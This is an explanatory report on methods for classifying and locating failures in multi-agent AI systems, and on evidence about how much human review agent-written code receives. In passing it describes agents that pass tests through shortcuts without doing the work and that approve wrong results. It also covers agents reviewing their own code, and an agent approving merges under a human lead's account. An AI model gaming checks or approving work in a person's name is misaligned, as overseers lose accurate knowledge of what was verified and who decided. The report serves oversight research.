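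Failure categories are most useful when every failure in a category needs the same fix. Two reports may both lack a summary table, one because the agent never made it and the other because the file didn't save. A company that labels both "incomplete" will look for a single fix, even though the two failures need different ones.

Having several people apply the definitions shows whether the words mean the same thing to each of them. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading if one category is very common. Suppose two readers each label 80 of 100 failures "incomplete" and the other 20 "wrong". They would agree on about 68 by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this:

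κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 84 of the 100, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more readers.

Trained readers can disagree even about a handful of categories. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three systems of cooperating agents doing web tasks. Three annotators with software experience practised together, then separately chose each failure's main category from four options. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62. A fourth annotator reviewed every case and changed the combined set of categories in 21% of them. So if one reader puts 30% of a company's failures in a category, another could easily arrive at a different figure.

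### General lists of failure modes

A company can also start from a published list. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design** covers modes such as disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing track of the conversation.
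- **Misalignment between agents** includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent has said.
- **Verification** includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

The Berkeley researchers drew up the list by reading transcripts. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 of them and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This agreement is high, but some of the 14 failure modes may have rarely appeared in such a small sample. The researchers also set up a language model to apply the list on a larger scale. Pitre and colleagues report that the full MAST dataset contains more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks.

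A shared list of failure types makes systems easier to compare, since "premature termination" has the same definition in each. But it can't include failures peculiar to a system its makers never saw. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three agent systems by hand. In one, RCLAgent, 95% of failures came from missing a critical trace or querying metrics incorrectly. Neither occurred in the other two systems, which work on code and mostly failed by writing incorrect code, dividing up the task badly, or editing the wrong place.

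The failures that occur depend on how a system is organised as well as on the kind of work. MAST is based on agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams in which each agent keeps its own private records. Several of the failures it lists have no counterpart in MAST, such as a capability that the rest of the team never discovers. Three MAST modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise in such teams.

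### Drawing the list from a system's own runs

Mert Cemri, who led the work on MAST, has since worked on replacing its fixed list with one made for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which uses language models for the reading, grouping and defining. The only fixed part is a division of failures into three kinds, according to where the repair belongs. System-level failures require changes to the software around the agents. Role-specific failures, such as a checker that approves everything, require changes to one agent's job. Domain-specific failures require giving the agent more knowledge of the task.

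AdaMAST first analyzes a sample of transcripts to identify the work involved, the agents' roles and what tends to go wrong. It then proposes failure modes of each kind, merges duplicates and drops any that the transcripts don't support. The median length of 203 lists made this way was 20 failure modes.

AdaMAST tests each new list of failures before anyone uses it. Four language models separately apply the list to five transcripts that weren't used to make it, then discuss their differences. If their average kappa is below 0.75, or the list covers too few of the failures they found, AdaMAST revises the definitions and repeats the test, up to five times in all. The threshold applies to broad areas of failure, not to individual modes. It also measures agreement among the models, which could all misread a transcript in the same way. Cemri and colleagues accept that passing the test shows only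 that a list is consistent.

One test of whether AdaMAST's lists make sense to people used 117 transcripts that four software experts had already annotated with 20 hand-written categories. When a panel of models labelled the transcripts with those categories, its kappa with the experts was 0.52. With AdaMAST's list, kappa rose to 0.68, and a more careful labelling procedure, compared with labels on which at least two experts agreed, gave 0.73. The models matched the experts better with the machine-made list than with the one the experts had used, perhaps partly because the machine-made definitions are easier for models to apply.

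Lists of failure modes differ a great deal between kinds of work. Cemri and colleagues compared six lists in pairs, dividing the number of modes both lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 modes would score if they shared five. It rose to 0.50 when they compared only broad families of failure, such as running out of context or getting stuck in a loop.

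It is less clear how much a custom list improves an agent's work. In one experiment, a coding agent called SWE-agent solved 25 of 50 software problems without pausing to review its work. It solved 30 when it paused at set points to review its recent steps without a list, 34 when it checked them against MAST, and 35 when it used AdaMAST's list. A second coding agent attempted 50 problems three times each and solved 64.0% without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST. The custom list did best with both agents, but MAST, a general list, provided much of the benefit. A company could reasonably start from MAST and add the failure modes it finds in its own transcripts.

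### Clustering failures automatically

In AdaMAST, models read a sample and then propose categories. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares all the failures mathematically to find groups, using single answers from a language model.

1. A language model compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
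3. A clustering program finds dense groups of vectors and sets aside those that belong to no group.
4. For each group, the program picks a few typical failures from the centre and a few from the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.
5. A language model reads these examples, names the shared mistake and states where it stops.

The description of the error is essential because vectors made from questions alone would group failures by topic. For example, tax questions would be grouped together whether the mistake was an outdated rate or an arithmetic error.

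Transcripts are even harder to compare without a summary. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent system five times on each of nine questions, then used two embedding models to search the 45 raw transcripts for runs on the same question. The ten closest matches to a transcript included 13% of the other runs on its question with one model and 22% with the other. Picking ten of the other 44 transcripts at random would find about 23%. The test was small, but its results don't support clustering raw transcripts.

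The correct answers in the fourth step keep the description from becoming too broad. Suppose a group of failed replies to customers all concern gift cards. If the most similar successful replies also concern gift cards, but only the failed ones involve a foreign currency, the currency is the better explanation. Someone who read only the failures might have rewritten the gift card instructions.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents. A model built 347 new test environments from 14 initial tasks, and 22 combinations of models and agent software produced 1,244 failures in those environments. For each failure, a language model recorded what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition, and what would have corrected it.

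ProbeAgent links two failures if their vectors are very similar, and asks a language model about many of the doubtful pairs. Links can chain together failures that have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even when A and C are quite different. In a trial on 961 failures, such chains put 650 of them in a single group. ProbeAgent therefore splits each group until its members are clearly more like one another than like any failure outside it. Splitting raised the number of groups in the trial from 23 to 505.

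The full set of 1,244 failures ended up with 536 descriptions. These are specific. For example, one covers agents that plan a necessary action but never take it, and another covers agents that keep researching until the run ends without creating the required file. But with one description for every two or three failures, the list is not much shorter than the original set. The variety of agents does not fully explain this, since a single agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 132 failures in 68 groups.

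Broad categories, by contrast, can group different failures together. When Huang and colleagues sorted the same 961 failures into eight fixed categories, "incomplete" contained 264 failures from 163 different groups. A useful list for a company probably has between eight and several hundred categories. Adjusting the setting for how distinct each group must be can make the list longer or shorter, but somebody has to choose that setting by checking whether the groups need different repairs.

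People have checked only a few of the descriptions. Two annotators each looked at 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the descriptions ProbeAgent assigned and rejected 83% of similar ones from other groups. Unlike the earlier method, ProbeAgent compares each group with similar failures rather than with successes, so its descriptions can distinguish one failure from another without showing how a failed run differs from a good one.

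### Testing whether a failure recurs

A convincing explanation of one failed run may describe a failure that will never happen again. ProbeAgent tests for this by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but didn't save the result, a new task could ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. The failure counts as recurring if it appears in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three.

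Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way, but had fewer than three new tasks for 25 of them. Of the other 94, 20 met the standard, 26 described mistakes that recurred less often, and 48, about half, described mistakes that the agent never repeated. Some of those 48 mistakes might have recurred with more attempts, but a company that rewrites its instructions after every plausible explanation will often be correcting a one-off error.

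This test is easy to copy. If a reviewer suspects that foreign currencies cause wrong refunds, the company can run the agent on a few new tasks with different customers and products but the same currencies. It has to check the new tasks carefully, though. Across 1,451 attempts to build a test, a reviewing model rejected 638 that had already passed automatic checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work.

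### Docent and the missing packages

A group of failures may have a cause outside the agent. The research organisation Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing agents' transcripts. On InterCode, a cybersecurity benchmark, Docent identified software packages that the agent had tried to use but that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, removing about 30% of its failures without any change to the model. Missing packages would also hold back models much newer than GPT-4o.

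In Docent's original workflow, a user described a behaviour, such as problems with the agent's environment. The tool searched the failed runs for it and clustered the results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent, though its documentation doesn't explain why. One likely drawback is that the clusters contain only what the search found, so the user must already have a rough idea of the problem.

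The newer workflow has fewer such limits. An AI agent plans the analysis and has a judge identify the decisive failures in each transcript. The agent groups these failures into common categories, then divides each category until it is specific enough to act on. In Transluce's example of a model that did worse than its predecessor, the agent compares the new model's failed runs with the old model's successful runs on the same tasks. It also checks whether the old model succeeded because it avoided the suspected mistake. The final report cites the runs behind each claim, so a person can check whether a category is real.

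### How many failures to read

Pitre and colleagues sorted 3,211 failed debates into six broad categories and 26 detailed ones. To measure how quickly the categories turn up as more failures are examined, they drew ten random samples of the debates at each of several sizes and counted how many categories appeared.

| Failed runs in the sample | Detailed categories found | Average number out of 26 |
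|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 24 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 25 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 26 |

Fifty runs were enough to find all six broad categories. The last few detailed categories took so long to find because they were very rare. By the same calculation as for clean samples, a mode that accounts for 5% of failures has a 92% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 failures, and one that accounts for 1% has a 39% chance. Misreading a tool's output occurred in only 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a sample of 50 debates would include it about one time in five.

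These figures make discovery look easier than it is, because the categories already existed. A reader without a list of categories may need three examples to notice a pattern, and a failure mode that accounts for 5% of failures has a 46% chance of appearing at least three times in a sample of 50. The test also can't detect a category that is missing from all 3,211 debates. The debates were between fairly small models and were mostly about exam-style questions and short programs. Agents that work for hours with files and tools probably fail in more ways.

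The common failure modes matter most at first, and they appear early. In several of the lists that Cemri and colleagues made, about a fifth of the modes accounted for 60% to 80% of recorded failures, so reading 50 failures should be enough to decide what to repair first.

The 50 have to be failures, however, and a weekly random sample of 200 outputs contains only about ten when the error rate is 5%, so the reviewer would need five weeks to collect them. Reading outputs that the automated judge has rejected would produce 50 in less than a week, but only of the kinds the judge can already detect.

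### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a company knows that a run failed, it may want to know which step caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, which agent was responsible. The standard test for this is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues list half a dozen methods, including AgenTracer. In the usual approach, they write, a large model reads each transcript separately, which is slow and can give a different diagnosis each time.

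*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentScope, a more structured method that summarises each step, checks the run for ten types of failure, and then chooses the one that best explains the bad result. The paper compared AgentScope with asking a model to read the whole transcript at once, and with asking it to judge one step at a time. The AgentScope ranges below cover three underlying models, tested with and without the correct answer to the task.

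| Set of failed runs | AgentScope names the exact step | Best result from a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 runs of automatically generated systems | 25–38% | 37% |
| Who&When, 58 runs of hand-built systems | 22–26% | 24% |
| AgentErrata, 303 runs with a planted fault | 28–35% | 18% |

AgentScope does clearly better only on AgentErrata, which Bi and colleagues built themselves from the same ten types of failure that it checks for. Scores are much higher when an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By that measure, AgentScope with GPT-4o reached 34% on the hand-built systems and 78% on the automatically generated ones, but runs of the latter tend to be short, so three steps either way can cover a good part of the transcript. The underlying models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their successors may do better, although GPT-5.1 wasn't consistently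 better than GPT-4o.

People agree with one another far more often. In Luan and colleagues' study, all three annotators chose the same step in 74% of the failed runs, and at least two did in 96%. The annotators had trained together and followed a precise instruction to mark the earliest step that the transcript showed to be at fault and that someone could act on. The runs were different from those in Who&When, so the gap between people and models is only approximate.

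Without such an instruction, several answers can be right. Suppose an agent opens an old price list at step 4, calculates a wrong total at step 9, skips its usual check at step 15 and sends the invoice at step 16. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the one that most affected the result. Bi and colleagues found that many of AgentScope's "wrong" answers with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of events. A company would want to know about both steps 4 and 15, because removing the old price list would prevent this error and restoring the check would catch others.

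Judges that don't see the transcript have even less evidence about why an agent failed. In *MAESTRO*, the test suite for cooperating agents, three additional judges received only the final response and the correct answer, and they disagreed about the detailed cause of failure.

Knowing which step went wrong can help with repairs. Luan and colleagues reran each failed task from the start up to three times, with or without criticism of the failed answer, and fixed at most 6.9% of the failures. When they instead replayed the recorded run up to a suspicious step, corrected the agent there and let it continue, they fixed 20.2% in one attempt.

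When they reran the same task with no changes, the original failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. So if a failure disappears after someone edits the instructions, the edit may not be the reason. A company should rerun the task several times with each version of the instructions and compare the results.

### Failures that never reach the pile

Nearly all of these studies begin with runs that some check had already marked as failed. Luan and colleagues started with 600 runs and, before annotation, excluded the 64 that hadn't failed the benchmark's check. Pitre and colleagues built their list only from debates that ended in a wrong answer. A silent failure that passes the check is never sorted, so the list has no category for it.

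In the company's usual week, a judge that accepts 40% of wrong outputs lets through 200 of the 500 failures. A list made from rejected outputs covers only the other 300. If the judge lacks this year's tax rate, "outdated tax rate" may never appear on the list, however many failures the company clusters. Epoch's low token limit could have been missing from such a list for the same reason.

Automatic checks often don't evaluate the requested outcome. The reviewing model found this flaw in 323 of the 1,451 attempts to build a test for ProbeAgent. Its job was to reject such drafts, but many companies have no second reviewer for their checks.

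Starting from failures also makes it hard to tell which mistakes matter, because successful runs contain mistakes too. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it how they had ended, and it found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failed debates might have tried to reduce reasoning errors, with little effect on the results.

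The biggest difference was in what Pitre and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, or keeping a mistaken view of the question after somebody has offered a correction. It appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since a group that keeps the wrong view to the end will seldom give the right answer. The model also labelled the failed debates with a prompt that assumed something had gone wrong, which may have exaggerated it.

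*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, and compared failed with successful runs. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, was the failure mode that best separated the two. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Incorrect verification is a better warning sign in Gemini 3 Flash than in GPT-OSS-120B, even though it appears in a smaller share of Gemini 3 Flash's failures. Suppose that 5% of all runs fail, as in the company's usual week. Among 10,000 runs, GPT-OSS-120B would show incorrect verification in 470 of the 500 failures and 4,750 of the 9,500 successes, so only 9% of the runs with this mode would be failures. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share would be 20%. Someone who read only the failures would think the GPT-OSS-120B result more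 important, because the mode was present in nearly all of that system's failures.

Long lists of failure modes are especially likely to produce false alarms. When Cemri and colleagues applied one of AdaMAST's lists to runs of the same tasks, they found a median of four modes in failed runs and three in successful ones. In another experiment, models predicted whether a run had succeeded. Making them go through the list one mode at a time lowered their accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, because they began to predict failure for successful runs. A human reviewer with a long checklist might make the same mistake.

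A company can correct for both problems with work it is already doing. Its weekly random sample of 200 outputs includes some that the judge accepted, and a reviewer who catches every failure among those will find about four. That adds up to about 50 silent failures in three months, enough to find the common failure modes that the judge misses. Customer complaints can add more. The transcripts the reviewer takes notes on should also include some successful runs, ideally with nothing to show which ones succeeded. The company can then give the lowest priority to repairing mistakes that are just as common in the successful runs.

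## What records of real code review show

All the methods described so far need a person to check at least some of the work. Software projects provide the best evidence of how often that happens. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, records which account opened each pull request (a proposed change to the code), who commented on or approved it, and whether the project merged it. Researchers can read these records for thousands of public projects. Similar records seldom exist for customer replies and market surveys, because nobody has to record that they read one before it was sent.

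### Changes with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular public projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests. Other agents were the only reviewers for 59% of those with a recorded review. People visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

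Projects that use agents may review everything lightly, so those figures don't show that agents' work gets less attention than people's. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared 9,616 agent-written changes with 5,574 human-written ones from the same projects.

| Recorded review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| Agents only | 41% | 35% |
| People and agents | 24% | 14% |
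| People only | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written changes at nearly the same rate, about 30% and 31%. Among changes that received any review, agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the agent-written ones and 52.93% of the human-written ones. AI review has become routine for both kinds of code, and Osmani cites a GitHub figure that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent. An AI reviewer can miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, so review by agents alone is weaker evidence of quality than review by a separate person.

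The content of people's comments differed more. In the shared projects, 26% of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Most of the other comments were put in a single category that combines detailed criticism with remarks such as "thanks", because annotators often disagreed about which was which. The share of changes with a recorded human evaluation is therefore probably below 30%.

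Many of the unreviewed changes went into use. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests, or about 24,000. Only 12,975 had any recorded review, so even if projects merged all of those, about 11,000 of the merged pull requests (46%) had none. Projects merged 83% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, and the median time to a decision on its changes was under an hour.

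### Why another study found more review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined a different collection of public projects and found much more human review than in the data Duma and colleagues used. In those data, at least 78% of merged agent-written changes had no recorded human participation, by the same calculation as before. In Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' collection, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for human-written changes.

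The difference is partly due to timing. Nachuma and Zibran downloaded that dataset in November 2025, so it can't include the following months, when review became more common in the other study. The definition of a review also matters. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though somebody might have approved it silently, so they would report less review of the same work than a study that counts silent approvals.

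Estimates of how closely people watch agents also depend heavily on which projects are studied. In the shared projects, 29% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, compared with 74% in all the other projects in the dataset.

The share of changes that went unreviewed can also depend on whether a study pools all changes or averages the rates of individual projects. If one project merges 1,000 agent-written changes without reviewing any, and nine others merge 100 each and review them all, 53% of the 1,900 changes are unreviewed, but the average rate across projects is only 10%. The first figure describes the code that went into use, and the second describes how projects usually behave. Duma and colleagues pooled all the changes, while Agarwal and colleagues plotted both the overall rate and the rate for the median project.

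Researchers also have to decide whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, whereas 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent examiner. They report that a larger share of agent-written changes than of human-written changes is reviewed if this developer counts as a reviewer, and a smaller share if not.

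More reviews don't necessarily mean better ones. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if projects review a larger share of changes but give each one less attention. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

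The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes it to a wider trend rather than to the agents. AI could still have contributed, for example if developers in both groups used it privately. A company that counts only how many changes received a review wouldn't notice that the reviews were becoming less careful.

### More code, longer reviews

Public records show who commented, but not whether a company got more work done. Chen and Stratton (2026) could study both in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* because they had data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data link companies' code changes and reviews to Jira, where teams list tasks, called issues, and close them when the work is finished.

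Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Suppose code output rises 40% at firms that adopt agents in March, and 10% over the same months at firms that haven't yet. The 30-point difference would be attributed to the agents. This assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security and legal approval takes much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm that reorganised its reviews in the month it bought agents would still distort the result.

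Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new figures from the paper's 14 November update. The estimated effects of agents in the two versions of the paper are as follows.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
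| Issues resolved | No significant change | +14%, borderline significance |

Finished work may therefore have started to rise, but much less than the amount of code. In the November version, firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request than they would have without agents. This could be because teams now put more work into each issue. In the August version, Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had grown.

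The extra code mostly waited for review. According to Woodruff, the time from opening a pull request to approving it rose 56%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, reviews took longer, and comments per change rose 39%. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on an earlier version of the study, says requests for revisions nearly doubled. People still did most of the reviewing, although 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a firm can't quickly add review capacity by hiring.

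*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) shows a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 180%, but raised the number of software releases by only 30%. Each release may now contain more changes, so the number of releases could understate the gain. Still, the result suggests that the gap isn't limited to Jellyfish's customers.

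### Worse drafts or stricter reviewers

Reviewers could be asking for more revisions because agents' drafts are worse or because the reviewers have become stricter. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, favours the first explanation because requests for changes nearly doubled while the average pull request didn't grow. Larger pull requests are therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but stricter reviewing still could.

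At least one company did become stricter after AI-generated code caused outages. It began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all such code, according to an engineer who was one of 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed. A single interview doesn't show how common these rules are.

Reviewers may also send back working code because they can't tell whether it works. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents said they didn't reject changes just because AI had written them, but they were more likely to postpone, audit or reject a change that came without a clear reason, evidence of testing, or a person who would answer for it later. A correct change with no explanation can therefore add to the count of revisions. The survey relied on self-reports and imagined cases, so respondents may act differently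 under pressure.

Rejected changes provide some evidence about reviewers' reasons. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent-written pull requests, half of which had been merged. Of the other 30, ten were rejected over disagreements about design, seven were incomplete, three broke a policy or process, and only two had failed the automatic checks. The sample was partly hand-picked, so the proportions are rough. But they suggest that both explanations are partly true, since an incomplete change is a poor draft and reviewers can reject good code for breaking a policy.

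The maintainers in METR's study weren't told who had written each change, so special rules for AI-written code can't explain why they rejected many that had passed the tests. Worse drafts are therefore probably at least part of the reason for the rise in revisions, though newer agents may write better ones.

A company could learn more from its own records. If a new rule caused the rise, requests for revisions should jump when the rule takes effect, not when the agents arrive. The company could also hide from reviewers who wrote a random selection of changes. If reviewers sent back agents' work just as often without knowing who wrote it, the quality of the work would be the more likely cause.

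The right fix depends on the answer. Better instructions for agents would improve poor drafts, and a required note on testing and ownership would help with unexplained ones. Adding reviewers would shorten the queue in either case but wouldn't reduce the number of changes they have to send back.

### What engineers report

Surveys can cover things that records leave out, such as how well reviewers understood the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies believe that their reviewers can't keep up. Respondents were also giving opinions about their own organisations, and people may describe their own reviewing generously.

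In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the purpose of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. These answers suggest that many manual reviews would miss a subtle failure, even if developers review as much code as respondents say.

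In addition, 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82%, because a person may look at the code after the agent has. The 82% is much harder to reconcile with the public projects, where most agent-written changes had no recorded review. Companies may supervise agents more closely than open-source projects do, and some of their reviews may leave no comment, but respondents may also overestimate how much code they read.

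The survey appears to conflict with Chen and Stratton's data on one point. Two-thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown, but according to Pipeline Mag their average size hadn't changed. Both could be right, because the survey covered different firms at a later date. But engineers with a longer queue might also remember the changes in it as larger, and a company can measure the size of its pull requests instead of relying on memory.

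### Failures that got past review

None of these figures shows how many failures reviewers missed. To count those, a company needs to know what happened to the code after it was merged, and few seem to find out. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, fewer than the 30% who said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools consume.

According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. If the number of developers stayed the same, a 36% rise in pull requests would mean about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra faults, and that the slower reviews are a sign that this safeguard is working.

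That is a reasonable interpretation, but bug reports include only the faults that someone noticed and recorded. Customers may not yet have used the new code, and busy engineers may fix a fault without filing a report. Woodruff also notes that the study has no data on outages, and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most. At Honeycomb, incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so the rate per change showed no such fall.

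Another possible measure is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, which is easy to find in a project's history. Nachuma and Zibran decided not to use reverts as a main outcome because teams also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise a program. Counting reverts probably also misses many faults, since engineers often correct a fault with a new change and leave the original in place.

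Later fixes would include those cases, but somebody has to connect each fix to the change that caused the fault. A program can look up the last edit to the lines that a fix alters. This works for a wrong formula, but if the fault is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace. A fix may also alter code that was correct until something around it changed.

A company that compares batches of changes, such as those from a new agent and its predecessor, should count reverts and fixes over the same number of days after each merge. Suppose teams eventually revert 2% of changes, half of them within two weeks. A two-week-old batch will show a revert rate of 1% and look twice as good as an older batch of the same quality.

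Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones can be just as misleading, because reviewers don't choose changes at random. Suppose a company merges 2,000 changes and its engineers review the 500 riskiest. Of those 500, 80 contain a failure and the engineers catch 40, so 8% of the reviewed changes still have one. If only 2% of the other 1,500 have a failure, the reviewed changes will have four times the failure rate, even though review halved it. The company could avoid this by choosing some changes of each kind at random for review and comparing how often those changes and the rest later need fixes.

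The most reliable approach is to draw a random sample of merged changes, wait perhaps three months, and have an engineer read each change along with everything that later happened to the same code. The engineer can tell a redesign from a repair and may find faults that nobody has reported. At 20 minutes each, 100 changes would take about 33 hours, so a company might do this only a few times a year.

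### What the record can't prove

A lack of comments on a pull request is weak evidence that nobody looked at it. Duma and colleagues stress that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without writing anything. In a small project, the developer who ran the agent may have watched it work and tested the result before opening the pull request.

A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person made the decision, either. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup with a three-person engineering team that required every change to have an approval from an account other than the author's. The study left out routine updates by a bot, and all 263 other merges into the main code from 3 October 2026 onward met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account.

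Manji, the technical lead, made some of those decisions and had the agent pass them on, but left others to the agent. GitHub's records look the same in both cases, and Manji kept no separate list. An outside researcher would have counted all 71 as human reviews. Giving agents their own accounts would reduce this confusion, but the company would still need to record who made each decision, because a person can tell an agent to approve something under the agent's name.

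These records may also be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Code usually has automatic tests, and a project can undo a bad change, so a quick review may be a sensible risk. A company can't undo a reply to a customer once the customer has acted on it, and a wrong figure in a research report may never cause a visible failure. Developers who review code also tend to know it already, whereas a manager may have asked for a market survey because nobody in the company knew the subject.

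A company could keep better records for its other work by asking reviewers to note something they checked. For a research report, the note might give one figure, the source they compared it with, and what they found. An agent could fill in the note too, but a second person could repeat a few of the checks in minutes.
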